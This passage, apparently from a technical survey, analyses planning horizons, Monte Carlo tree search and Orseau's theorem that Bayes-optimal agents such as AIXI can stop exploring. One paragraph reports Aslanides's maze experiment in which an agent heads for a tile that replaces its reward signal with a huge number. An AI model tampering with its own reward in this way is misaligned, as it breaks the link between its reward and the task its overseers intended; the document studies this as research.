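| Total reward over a lifetime of 100 steps | Step 100 | 0.99 |
| The next reward | Step 2 | 0.50 |
| The sum of the next two rewards | Never | 0 |
| The same sum, discounted with γ = 0.99 | Step 10 or 11 | About 0.9 |

At step 1 acting gives a reward of 0, so the agent that counts only the next reward is indifferent between acting and waiting. The table shows the case where it waits. All four agents know their environment perfectly, yet the agent with a two-step window does worse than the agent with a one-step window.

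A program that searches to a fixed depth before every action also plans over a moving window. With a depth of 6, the agent at step 1 gives the reward at step 7 no weight, but at step 2 it gives that reward a positive weight. The weights at step 2 are not proportional to those at step 1, so the agent can change its plans even if its discount function is geometric.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes the first practical approximation of AIXI. It defines AIXI itself with a moving window and no discounting. Once that version of AIXI had learned the rule in Hutter's example, it too would wait forever.

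### Hutter's options

In 2003 Hutter looked for a horizon that would suit every task and found a drawback in each candidate. A fixed lifetime is hard to set in advance, because how long people run an agent often depends on how well it performs. A window proportional to the agent's age needs no fixed time scale, but someone has to choose the proportion, and Hutter was uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the start.

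He preferred to give step k the discount weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so those steps keep a substantial weight, and the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer can still make the agent more impatient by making later rewards smaller.

Another option is to let the lifetime grow without limit and take an action that is optimal for arbitrarily long lifetimes. If there are finitely many actions, at least one qualifies. But Hutter warns that "immortal agents are lazy". In his example, an agent that works for s days without reward can then take s² days of holiday, with a reward of 1 for each. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100, which earns 100. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 of holiday would earn about 73. With a lifetime of 10,100 days,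 the best plan is to work for 100 days first. As the lifetime grows, the first holiday comes later, and an agent with an infinite lifetime works forever and earns nothing. The agent already knows its environment, so a better prior would not help.

Hutter left the question open. He thought any large lifetime with a short description might work, such as 2^(2^16) steps, but also that the horizon might be a central problem for planning in AI generally. He conjectured that the infinite limit works in environments where consequences are less spread out in time than in the holiday example.

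### Searching by sampling

An exact search to depth m has to consider every action and every percept at each step, so it has (number of actions × number of percepts)^m branches. The agent in the 10×10 maze has 5 actions and up to 48 percepts (16 patterns of neighbouring walls × 3 rewards). Six steps could give 240⁶ branches, about 190 trillion, although most of those percepts are impossible at any given place.

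Veness and colleagues replaced the exact search with ρUCT, a Monte Carlo tree search that works with any environment model ρ. A Bayesian agent uses its mixture ξ as the model. The program builds a tree whose nodes are possible future histories, and stores at each node the number of visits and the average total reward that followed. Each sample has four phases:

1. Selection: starting from the present history, the program chooses actions and draws percepts from the model until it reaches the edge of the tree.
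2. Expansion: it adds a new node there.
3. Simulation: it continues with random actions until the path is m steps long.
4. Backup: it uses the rewards on the path to update the averages of the nodes it passed through, and adds one to their visit counts.

To draw a percept from the mixture, the program picks an environment at random according to the current weights and samples the percept from it. As in the exact search, it updates the weights after each simulated percept and restores the original weights at the end of the sample.

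In the selection phase, the program tries each action once and then chooses the action a with the highest

V̂(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C × √(ln T(h) / T(ha)).

Here V̂(ha) is the average total reward after taking a at history h, α and β are the lowest and highest possible rewards, and T counts visits. The first term is larger for actions that have done well, and the second, which is scaled by the constant C, is larger for actions with few visits. Suppose C = 1 and the program has sampled the left lever 80 times, with a scaled average of 0.50, and the right lever 20 times, with a scaled average of 0.35. The left lever scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74 and the right scores 0.35 + 0.48 = 0.83, so the program samples the right lever next.

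When the agent has used all its samples, it takes the action with the highest average. With a suitable C, the estimates converge to the exact values for a search of depth m as the number of samples grows, but those values exclude everything beyond that depth.

Aslanides and colleagues give the worst-case cost of one decision as proportional to

samples × depth × environments in the model class × actions.

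With 600 samples, a depth of 6, 100 environments and 5 actions, the bound comes to 1.8 million operations. It is loose because the program compares the actions and updates the environments separately at each simulated step, so the operations for these two tasks add rather than multiply. Aslanides reports that planning takes well over 99% of the agent's computing time.

### Six steps out of 459

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon in the maze experiments was 459 steps, but the search went only 6 steps deep.

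| Search depth | Share of the discount weight covered | Sequences of actions (5 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 25 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 15,625 |
| 12 | 11.4% | About 244 million |
| 69 | 50% | About 10⁴⁸ |
| 459 | 99% | About 10³²¹ |

The agent therefore based its actions on about 6% of the weight that its discount function assigns to the future. A depth of 6 would cover 99% of the weight only if γ were about 0.46. With 600 samples, the agent cannot even try all 15,625 sequences of six actions, let alone the percepts that might follow each.

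Aslanides varied the search depth for AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, while keeping the budget fixed at 600 samples, and found that depth had little effect on its performance. For a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior, a depth of 2 is often enough, because the agent can move from one unvisited tile to the next as long as it meets few dead ends.

The number of samples mattered more. With very few, AIμ never found the dispenser, even though it had been given the location. With more, its reward approached the optimum, and Aslanides considers 400 a realistic minimum. A Bayesian agent needs more than that, since drawing percepts from a mixture adds randomness. The program also wastes many samples on plans such as left, right, left, right, because it doesn't detect that the agent is back where it started.

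Search depth matters most when a reward is a fixed number of steps away. In Aslanides's version of the ring environment, one action always gives a reward of 4, and the other gives 1,000 after six consecutive uses. A search to depth 5 therefore finds a total of 20 from the first action and nothing from the second, while a search to depth 6 finds 24 and 1,000. AIμ took the small reward at every depth below 6 and went round the ring at depths of 6 and above.

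Even with sufficient depth, success depended on C. The search reliably found the large reward for values from 0.05 to 0.5. With C = 0.01, it settled on the small reward before trying enough alternatives. With C = 1 or more, it spread its samples so widely that it found the large reward only some of the time.

### Rewards just out of reach

An agent with a short search can fail even when it has nothing left to learn. Aslanides considered a model class in which the agent knows the whole maze, including the dispenser, but not its own starting position. The agent works out its position within a few steps. If the dispenser is then more than 6 steps away, the search doesn't reach it, and the agent does very badly.

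When the agent had to look for the dispenser, it visited most of the tiles near the start, then moved deeper into the maze, where the mixture placed more weight, without checking the rest. Going back for the unchecked tiles later would have required a plan longer than 6 steps.

Aslanides and colleagues also use the short search to explain why the agent's reward was lower with a dispenser that always gave a reward. Once the agent has ruled out every tile within 6 steps, all plans that avoid the walls lose 1 reward per step, so the search cannot distinguish between them. With the less reliable dispenser, a tile visited once without a reward still has a weight of about 0.0025. The expected reward from the dispenser on another visit is then about 0.19, so the plans still differ in value. The explanation is plausible, but the reported tests of depth do not test it because they used AIμ, which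 has no locations to eliminate.

Thompson sampling did even worse. In these experiments the agent kept each environment it drew for m steps, where m is the search depth, used in place of the effective horizon. If the drawn environment placed the dispenser more than 6 steps away, the agent could not plan a route to it. A larger m would let the agent plan longer routes, but it would also keep the agent at wrong tiles for longer, even though four visits without reward are enough to reject a tile with over 99% confidence. In 50 runs, the agent never found the dispenser before step 50. Thompson sampling needs less computation per sample because it plans with one environment at a time. When both agents had a depth of 10 and 100 milliseconds per action, the gap between them narrowed.

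Aslanides also built a maze with a tile that lets the agent replace its reward signal with a number of about 10¹⁶. The agent looked for the dispenser as usual until this tile came within 6 steps, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action gave the maximum reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything else. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of that size 1,000 steps away has a discounted value of about 4 × 10¹¹, so an exact planner that knew of the tile would have set out immediately. The short search delayed the self-modification but did not remove the incentive for it.

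### When one step is enough

Looking further ahead can also make an agent more vulnerable to a bad prior. Suppose the dogmatic prior holds the agent to a policy π that predicts only every third bit correctly, and the environment that punishes deviations has a posterior weight of 0.909. After enough steps, the agent can tell with near certainty when π's next prediction will be wrong. If γ = 0.9 and the search is unlimited, following π at such a step is still worth about 0.3, because π will be right again later, while deviating is worth at most 0.091. The agent therefore gives an answer it expects to be wrong.

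For an agent that counts only the next reward, following π at that step is worth almost 0 and deviating is worth almost 0.091, so it deviates. It receives a reward of 1, which rules out the environment with the threat.

Hutter proved that this one-step agent makes at most a constant times 2^K errors, however long it runs, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. Each error rules out at least one program of no more than about K bits, and there are only about 2^K of those. By the invariance theorem, the number of errors therefore stays finite under every universal prior.

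The bound is far weaker than the one for pure prediction. For a 30-bit program, it allows on the order of a billion errors, while Solomonoff induction makes at most 30. Hutter suspected that a bound proportional to K also holds for the agent, because he could not construct a sequence on which the agent did worse.

A horizon of one step is enough here because a prediction has no effect on the later bits. The agent needs a longer horizon for the two levers and the ring, where the benefit of the better action comes only later.

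### Depth and model error

Errors in the model can also make a shallower search better. Suppose that each simulated step has a probability of at most δ of departing from what would really happen. After i steps, the forecast is still right with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^i. If the agent makes the best plan it can find at depth m and follows it, its value falls short of the optimum by at most

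γ^m + 2(1 − γ) × the sum of γ^(i−1) × (1 − (1 − δ)^i) for i from 1 to m.

The first term covers the rewards left out of the search. The second covers errors in the rewards included, and is doubled because the agent may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one. Adding a step lowers the bound only if the forecast for that step is more likely to be right than wrong. The bound is therefore lowest at a depth of 692 steps for δ = 0.001, 68 for δ = 0.01 and 6 for δ = 0.1, whatever the discount factor.

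A deep search is most likely to mislead a Bayesian agent about actions it doesn't take, since its forecasts for those can stay wrong.

Nan Jiang and colleagues studied this connection in a 2015 paper, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, and recent experiments with learned models show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a trained model fixed and varied only the search depth on four tasks, and the best depth was between 6 and 14 on each. At a depth of 20, performance on three tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard depth of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. The planner receives a real observation and plans again at every step, so it can do well without accurate forecasts 20 steps ahead.

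Perfect forecasts remove this penalty. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes how profit then levels off beyond a certain planning window, so that a longer window only adds computing time. It treats the best window under uncertain forecasts as a separate quantity.

In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), language-model agents also planned less accurately further ahead. Every model's accuracy fell as the number of steps it had to predict rose from one to three. But the benchmark measured whether the plans were correct, not how much reward they earned. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets three in a row right only about 73% of the time, though the longer plan may still be more useful.

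One-step accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model will work for long-horizon planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel on the TwoRoom task. The version that predicted the next step best was the worst at long-horizon planning. One possible reason is that a more accurate model makes extreme actions look clearly best, and the planner's objective penalises them only at the end of the horizon. However, the versions also differed in how much past context they used, and three versions are too few to separate the effect of context from that of accuracy.

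## Why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal

AIXI searches without limit and its model class contains every computable environment, so its failures cannot come from a short planning horizon or a missing hypothesis. They can come from a bad prior, but Orseau proved that no choice of prior makes AIXI asymptotically optimal.

### Orseau's theorem

In 2010 Orseau proved that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, can remain suboptimal. He extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any static prior, meaning one that changes only through Bayes' rule. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way.

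In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, Orseau (2013) again proves that AIXI can be suboptimal, but adds that its behaviour is still the most rational. Leike restates this theorem and gives a short proof.

Take any model class that contains all computable environments, any prior that gives each of them positive weight, and any agent π that is Bayes-optimal for that prior. Then the class contains an environment ν and there is a step t₀ such that, with probability 1,

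V∗(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h) = 1/2 at every step from t₀ on.

### The proof

The proof uses an environment μ, in which exploring never leads to higher reward, and an environment ν, in which exploring would lead to higher reward, but only after the agent has stopped doing it.

In μ the agent starts at home, where it can stay or leave. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Leaving starts a trip that gives no reward, whatever the agent does on the way, and ends back at home. A trip that starts at step t lasts for the effective horizon Hₜ(1/t), so at most a fraction 1/t of the agent's discount weight remains when it returns. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.99, a trip takes 688 steps if it starts at step 1,000 and 1,375 steps if it starts at step 1,000,000. With quadratic discounting, a trip that starts at step 1,000 takes 999,000 steps. The best policy in μ is to stay at home forever, which has value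 1/2.

Suppose that the Bayes-optimal agent, acting in μ, takes infinitely many trips.

1. When it leaves home at step t, its true value is at most 1/t, because it earns nothing until all but 1/t of the weight has gone. At the starts of its trips, its true value therefore tends to 0.
2. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own estimate of its value approaches the true value. So at the starts of its trips, the estimate tends to 0 too.
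3. But the estimate can never fall below w(μ)/2. The plan of staying at home forever is worth 1/2 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment, so under the mixture it is worth at least w(μ | h)/2. The agent follows the plan with the highest value under the mixture, so its estimate is at least that high. And w(μ | h) never drops below w(μ), because μ gives probability 1 to every percept that arrives and the mixture cannot give more.

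The estimate cannot both tend to 0 and stay above a fixed positive number, so the agent takes only finitely many trips. (For the third step, Leike's printed proof refers to an inequality that runs the wrong way, but the bound follows from the average over environments, as above.)

Let t₀ be a step by which the agent is home from its last trip, and let ν be an environment identical to μ before t₀. From t₀ on in ν, staying at home gives reward 1/2, but leaving gives reward 1 immediately and at every later step. The agent receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it takes the same actions and stays at home forever. From t₀ on, its value is 1/2 and the optimal value is 1, a gap of 1/2. Both environments are deterministic, so if the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, its behaviour is deterministic too.

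The figure of 1/2 depends only on the reward for staying. If that reward is 0.01, the agent's estimate still cannot fall below w(μ)/100, so the trips still stop. The gap in ν is then 0.99.

### How many trips the agent takes

Suppose w(μ) = 1/1000 and the reward for staying is again 1/2. Then the agent's estimate of its own value can never fall below 0.0005. If it leaves home at step 10,000, its true value is at most 0.0001, so it overestimates its value by at least 0.0004. By on-policy convergence, an error of that size can occur only finitely often.

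The number of trips the agent takes is limited. Let u be the weight of μ when a trip starts at step t. The agent expects at least u/2 from a plan that yields at most 1/t if the trip goes as μ predicts, so it must give a probability of at least u/2 − 1/t to the trip going differently. When the trip goes as μ predicts, Bayes' rule divides u by at most 1 − u/2 + 1/t. The reciprocal 1/u then falls by at least 1/2 − 1000/t, which is at least 1/4 from step 4,000 on. Since 1/u starts at no more than 1,000 and never goes below 1, the agent takes fewer than 4,000 trips after step 4,000, and fewer than 8,000 in total. For AIXI, each extra bit in the shortest program for μ halves w(μ) and doubles this limit.

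The limit is so high because it covers priors that are badly wrong about the reward for staying at home. An agent that knows from the start that this reward is 1/2 will leave only if it thinks the trip has at least about an even chance of success. Each failed trip then roughly doubles the weight of μ, which passes 1/2 after about nine trips.

None of this fixes the date of the last trip. The agent may wait a very long time between one trip and the next.

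### Why the evidence never corrects the agent

Suppose w(μ) = 1/1000 and w(ν) = 1/1,000,000, so that μ starts out a thousand times as probable as ν. Bayes' rule changes this ratio only when the two environments give a percept different probabilities, which happens only if the agent leaves home after t₀. It never does, so the ratio is still a thousand to one after a billion steps at home. The failed trips before t₀ don't change the ratio either, because μ and ν predicted them equally well, so they raise both weights by the same factor.

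Like the agent stuck on the left lever, this one expects 1/2 and receives 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. At some point the agent judges that its current strategy is good enough and further exploration is not worthwhile. If the environment changes after that, the agent does not find out. What counts as good enough depends on what the agent expects elsewhere, and in the version above it settles for 0.01.

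Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that Bayesian learners that only observe can also stay wrong forever. In one of their examples, a statistician estimates the centre of a set of measurements without knowing how the errors are distributed. With some reasonable-looking priors and true error distributions, the posterior concentrates on wrong values for the centre, however many measurements arrive. Lattimore and Hutter find Orseau's result a bit reminiscent of this work but note that the details of the failure are very different.

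The statistician has plenty of relevant data, but the prior gives the true error distribution zero weight. There are uncountably many possible error distributions, and the prior gives positive weight only to neighbourhoods of the true one, so the bound of 1/w(μ) on how far the mixture can underestimate the truth is useless. AIXI's class is countable and its prior gives the true environment positive weight, so AIXI would learn to predict correctly if it only had to watch. It fails because it stops collecting the data that would distinguish μ from ν. The statistician can look for a prior that works for the problem, but no prior makes a Bayes-optimal agent succeed in every computable environment.

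### What the theorem rules out, and what it assumes

In ν the agent acts suboptimally nearly all the time, so it is neither weakly nor strongly asymptotically optimal. If t₀ is 1,000,000, the average gap over the first 10,000,000 steps is at least 0.45, and it tends to 1/2 as the number of steps grows. The agent also isn't asymptotically optimal in mean, because nothing here is random and the expected gap therefore equals the actual gap.

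Allowing a fixed tolerance does not help either. With a small enough reward for staying at home, the gap exceeds any tolerance below 1. (For deterministic policies in general, Kim and Lee cite a result that rules out tolerances below 1/4.)

The proof needs w(μ) to be positive, so μ must be in the model class. A program for μ must compute how long each trip lasts, which requires calculating how much discount weight is left at each step. Leike therefore assumes that the discount function is computable.

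That is a mild assumption. Lattimore and Hutter point out that all the well-known discount functions are computable. The proof also still works if a trip lasts longer than necessary, so the program only needs an upper bound on the effective horizon. But the proof does not cover the discount weights that Hutter preferred in 2003, 2^(−K(k)) for step k. With those weights the horizon outgrows every computable function, so no program can make all the trips long enough.

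The only other thing the program for ν needs is the number t₀. Nobody can calculate t₀ from the definition of AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. But the program only has to contain t₀ as a constant, and for every whole number there is a program that contains it.

The class could also be much smaller, because the proof uses only μ and copies of μ in which leaving becomes worthwhile at some later time. Any Bayes-optimal agent that gives μ positive weight fails in one of these copies, provided the class contains copies with arbitrarily late times.

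### An agent that stops after three tries

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example small enough to calculate. The left lever always pays 1/2. The right lever pays 0 until it opens and 1 from that step on, but it may never open. The agent gives a prior weight of 1/2 to "never opens" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to opening at step i, counting steps from 0. The weights for opening (1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on) add up to the remaining 1/2. The discount factor is 0.9.

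Early on, exploring pays. Suppose the agent pulls the right lever at step 0, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise goes back to the left lever for good. The lever pays with probability 1/4, and a failure costs one reward of 1/2, so the plan is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying.

Now suppose the agent has pulled the right lever at step 100 and received nothing. That rules out every opening date up to 100, and the weight of "never opens" rises to 102/103. Even if the next pull were certain to succeed in all the remaining environments, it would be worth only

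(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again.

Cohen and colleagues don't work out the full Bayes-optimal policy, but it follows from two quantities. After a failure at step s, "never opens" has weight (s + 2)/(s + 3), and a pull at a later step n succeeds with probability (n − s)/((s + 3)(n + 2)). A last attempt is worthwhile only if this probability exceeds 1/11. This threshold is the same as for the rich and barren environments at γ = 0.9, where the rich one had to have more than a tenth of the barren one's weight.

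Working backwards from there gives the best dates. Trying first at step 0 and then continuing optimally is worth 0.624. Waiting until step 1 is worth 0.633, and waiting until step 2 is worth 0.632. So the agent waits one step, because the lever is then more likely to have opened. If it keeps failing, it behaves as follows:

| Pull of the right lever | Chance that it pays | Weight of "never opens" after a failure |
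|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| Step 7 | 0.167 | 0.900 |
| Step 106 | 0.092 | 0.991 |
| Any later step | Below 0.0092 | The agent does not try |

The agent learns nothing between steps 8 and 105, since the left lever pays 1/2 in every environment. But more possible opening dates go by, so the chance that the right lever has opened keeps growing. It passes 1/11 at step 98, and the discounted gain from one more pull of the right lever is greatest if the agent waits until step 106. If that pull fails, the chance stays below 1/100 however long the agent waits.

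If the lever opens at step 107, the agent earns 1/2 forever when it could earn 1. In the theorem's notation, μ is the environment where the lever never opens, ν is the environment where it opens at step 107, and t₀ is 107.

### Why the trips have to get longer

The agent loses one step of reward on a failed pull in this example, but almost all the available reward on a failed trip in Orseau's μ. The trips must be long because the theorem covers every computable discount function and every prior.

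With quadratic discounting, the agent at the two levers would never stop trying. As it ages, one step takes up a smaller and smaller share of its remaining discount weight, so a pull is worthwhile at ever smaller chances of success. After a failure at a late step s, trying once more at any time after about step 2s is better than giving up, but the best time is about step 3.7s. The agent therefore tries again each time its age has nearly quadrupled, and eventually finds any lever that opens. In μ, the length of the trips grows with the agent's horizon, so a longer horizon does not reduce the share of discount weight they take up.

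If exploring sacrificed little reward, a dogmatic prior could also keep an agent exploring by making it follow a policy such as "pull the right lever at every tenth step". This fails in μ because a policy that keeps taking trips has a value close to 0 whenever a late trip begins, and the threat of punishment cannot keep the agent on a policy from which it expects almost no reward.

### Every prior fails somewhere, some fail almost everywhere

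Orseau's theorem and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior both show AIXI failing to explore. Orseau proved that for any prior, there is an environment in which the agent fails. That environment may be odd, and the agent may do well in every task anyone cares about. Leike and Hutter instead choose a prior that can make AIXI fail at simple tasks, including bandit problems, Markov decision processes and sequence prediction.

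An agent that fails because of a dogmatic prior may never try an alternative, whereas the agent in Orseau's proof can have a sensible prior, try the alternative many times, and stop only after the results have been bad for long enough.

Avoiding dogmatic priors therefore prevents the failures at simple tasks, but a better prior does not make the agent asymptotically optimal. If a designer learns of ν and raises its weight to 0.99, the new agent does well in ν. But the new agent also has a last trip, and there is another environment in which it stays at home too long. No single environment makes every Bayes-optimal agent fail, since for any given environment some prior puts nearly all its weight there.

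### Whether ν is a fair test

The construction of ν can look like a trick, because we first find when the agent stops exploring and then put the reward in a part of the environment it no longer visits.

But the construction requires very little knowledge of the agent. Any opening date after t₀ works, so each agent fails in infinitely many environments. Every agent whose last trip in μ comes before step 10¹⁰⁰ fails in the environment that opens at that step, whatever the agent's prior. That environment also has a short description, so a universal prior need not give it an especially low weight. And asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment in the class, so an environment chosen with the agent in mind is a legitimate counterexample.

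The objection is stronger when it is based on the agent's own weights. In the example with the opening dates, the agent eventually gets the best available value in only 108 environments: the 107 in which the lever opens by step 106, and the one in which it never opens. It fails to do so in the infinitely many others, but their total prior weight is only 1/216, less than half a percent. After the third failure, another pull would give up about 0.05 in expected value and could gain at most 0.005.

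Given the agent's weights, stopping is the right decision, and any other policy would do worse on average. This is presumably why Orseau calls the behaviour the most rational one. Cohen and colleagues also find it reasonable, though their reason is the danger of exploring. Telling AIXI about the theorem would not change its behaviour, because the mixture already gives every possible late opening its proper weight.

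This supports the agent's decision but not Hutter's conjecture, which was about every computable environment rather than the average. It also doesn't support the weights. An agent that considers ν a thousand times less likely than μ has no evidence for that ratio, since everything it has seen fits both environments equally well. The ratio comes entirely from the prior, which for AIXI depends on the choice of universal machine.

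In the example, the prior weight on "never opens" determines whether the agent can stop for good, and how early. With a weight of 0.5, a failure at step 8 or later is enough. With a weight of 0.05, and the other weights increased in proportion, it takes a failure at step 188 or later. Every positive weight has such a threshold. With a weight of exactly 0, the agent would never stop trying, but before each new attempt it would wait until its age had grown by roughly a tenth or more since the last. It would then find every lever that opens, and if the lever never opened, its pulls would take up a vanishing fraction of its time. This agent is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal in all of these environments, including the one its prior rules out.

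## Where the Bayes-optimal agent does become optimal

In Orseau's proof, an agent that explores loses nearly all the reward it could still collect, however old it gets. In some classes of environments, the agent loses less of its remaining reward by exploring as it ages, and there the Bayes-optimal agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Hutter found a sufficient condition for this in 2002, eight years before Orseau's result.

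### The self-optimizing theorem

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls a policy self-optimizing if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class. The theorem is easiest to follow in Leike's later version. Let h be the history that the Bayes-optimal agent has produced in μ before step t. Suppose there are policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on such that, for every environment ν in the model class,

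V∗(ν, h) − V(πₜ, ν, h) → 0 with probability 1 as t grows.

Then the agent's own optimality gap in μ also tends to 0 with probability 1. If the condition holds for every μ in the class, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.

The policies πₜ serve only as a standard of comparison. No agent has to follow them, and they need not be consistent with one another. For example, π₁₀₀ can be a plan to start exploring at step 100, and π₁₀₁ a plan to start exploring at step 101.

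In the proof, π_ξ is the Bayes-optimal policy, and the shortfall of a policy π in an environment ν is V∗(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h). The proof uses the average of a policy's shortfalls over all environments, weighted by the posterior.

1. The agent's gap in μ, multiplied by w(μ | h), is one term of the average for π_ξ. No shortfall is negative, so this term is at most the whole average.
2. For any policy π, the average shortfall equals the weighted average of V∗(ν, h) minus V(π, ξ, h). The first part is the same for every policy, and π_ξ has the highest value under ξ. So no policy has a smaller average shortfall than π_ξ, and in particular πₜ does not.

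Together these give

w(μ | h) × [V∗(μ, h) − V(π_ξ, μ, h)] ≤ Σ w(ν | h) × [V∗(ν, h) − V(πₜ, ν, h)].

If πₜ has an average shortfall of 0.0001 and μ has a posterior weight of 0.01, the agent's gap is at most 0.01.

We still have to show that the right-hand side tends to 0 and that w(μ | h) does not. Each shortfall on the right tends to 0 by assumption. (In an infinite class, the environments outside some finite set start with a tiny total weight, which is unlikely ever to grow much, so they add little to the sum.) The true environment's weight w(μ | h) can fall, but the expected value of its reciprocal never rises, so with probability 1 the weight stays above some positive number.

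### Whose history counts

In his abstract, Hutter gives the condition as the existence of self-optimizing policies for the class. The Bayes-optimal agent can fail even when another policy succeeds, although that wording suggests otherwise. This happens even with the two levers. In all three environments (rich, barren and coin), a policy that tries the right lever once and then keeps to the better lever has a gap of 0 from step 2 on. But with γ = 0.9 and the pessimistic weights, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the right lever.

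The theorem doesn't apply because it requires policies πₜ that do well on the history the Bayesian agent produces, and that history contains only left pulls. Even after a million of them, no policy has a small shortfall in both environments, because trying the right lever has a shortfall of 0.05 in the barren one and not trying it has a shortfall of 1/2 in the rich one.

Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion because the version in Hutter's 2005 book is not explicit about how the histories arise. But the 2002 paper mentions that one usually has to prove the condition for all possible sequences of past actions.

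With quadratic discounting the condition holds. A pull at step t carries only 1/(t + 1) of the remaining discount weight, so the shortfall from trying the right lever in the barren environment is 1/(2(t + 1)), which tends to 0. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will try the right lever, even with the pessimistic weights of 0.03 for rich and 0.67 for barren. One pull becomes better than none at step 22, and the best step for it is 43. If the right lever gives no reward, the agent returns to the left one permanently.

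Leike's version also covers histories that some other policy has produced. If that policy explores enough, a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over from it late enough does almost as well as possible. An agent could therefore explore first and then switch to the Bayes-optimal policy, but the right time to switch depends on how close its value is to V∗(μ, h), which it can't check without knowing μ.

### Ergodic processes with a growing horizon

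Hutter's main application is to Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Such a process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The agent can then always return to any state, so no action can do permanent damage.

This makes it possible to ignore the history. Let πₜ be the policy that, starting at step t, acts at random for Δ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from those steps alone, and then does what would be best if the estimates were right. Random actions eventually reach every state. With 5 states, 2 actions and non-zero transition probabilities of at least 1/2, they reach any given state within four steps with a probability of at least (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. The error in the estimates, and in the resulting value, shrinks in proportion to 1/√Δ.

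The random phase's share of the discount weight must also tend to 0. With quadratic discounting, the first Δ steps after step t carry a share of Δ/(t + Δ). If Δ is √t, a random phase starting at step 1,000,000 lasts 1,000 steps and takes up about 0.1% of the remaining weight. One starting at step 10¹² lasts a million steps and takes up about 0.0001%. The estimation error and this share both tend to 0 whatever the agent did before, so the theorem's condition holds on the Bayesian agent's own history. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of ergodic finite Markov decision processes if γₜ₊₁/γₜ tends to 1.

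Hutter also proves a version for an undiscounted lifetime of m steps and gives a convergence rate. If the first m^(2/3) steps are random, they take up a fraction m^(−1/3) of the lifetime, and the estimation error is of the same order. For a lifetime of a million steps, that means 10,000 random steps and a loss of the order of 1%. When the class is finite, the Bayes-optimal agent matches this rate up to a factor of 1/w(μ).

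In the environment μ in Orseau's proof, the length of a trip depends on the step at which it starts, so μ is not a finite Markov decision process. In an ergodic finite process, any fixed detour eventually becomes short compared with a growing horizon.

With a fixed discount factor, the Bayes-optimal agent may not become optimal even in this class. Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can lock it into a bad policy. The punishment for deviating can be a corridor of 1,000 states without reward that leads back to the start, which keeps the process ergodic. With γ = 0.99, only 0.004% of the discount weight is left at the end of the corridor.

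AIXI's much larger class never had a comparable theorem. In 2009, a year before Orseau's result, Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* described the convergence results for AIXI as much weaker than those for pure prediction.

### Giving up on the better arm

A fixed discount factor can cause failure even without a threat of punishment or an extreme prior. Suppose a bandit has two arms. The known arm pays 1/2 at every step. The uncertain arm pays 1 with probability 2/3 if it is good and 1/3 if it is bad, and otherwise pays 0. The agent assigns prior probability 1/2 to each case and has discount factor γ = 0.9.

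Each reward of 1 doubles the odds that the arm is good, and each reward of 0 halves them. So the agent's beliefs depend only on the number of 0s minus the number of 1s.

| Failures minus successes | Weight of "good" | Best plan that starts with the uncertain arm | Known arm forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.494 | 0.500 |

The agent keeps pulling the uncertain arm until failures outnumber successes by two. Then it switches to the known arm and stays there forever, like the agent stuck on the left lever.

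If the uncertain arm is good, failures at some point outnumber successes by two with probability (1/2)² = 1/4. When this happens, after six pulls on average, the agent permanently abandons the better arm. Its gap then stays at 1/6, so it is not asymptotically optimal in any of the senses defined earlier.

More patience makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The agent stops trying the arm when the odds that it is good fall below a threshold, which is about 6(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1.

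### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists studied this failure decades before anyone applied the theory to AIXI. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild treated a shop's possible prices as the arms of a bandit. As Keskin and Zeevi describe it in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (2017), Rothschild asked whether a Bayesian who maximises discounted profit must choose the best arm infinitely often. The answer is no. With positive probability, the seller never identifies the best price, a failure usually called incomplete learning.

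Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof for discounted bandits with any number of arms. It generalises Rothschild's result, which was for two arms that either pay or don't, and a 1992 theorem by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram, which required a prior with finitely many possibilities.

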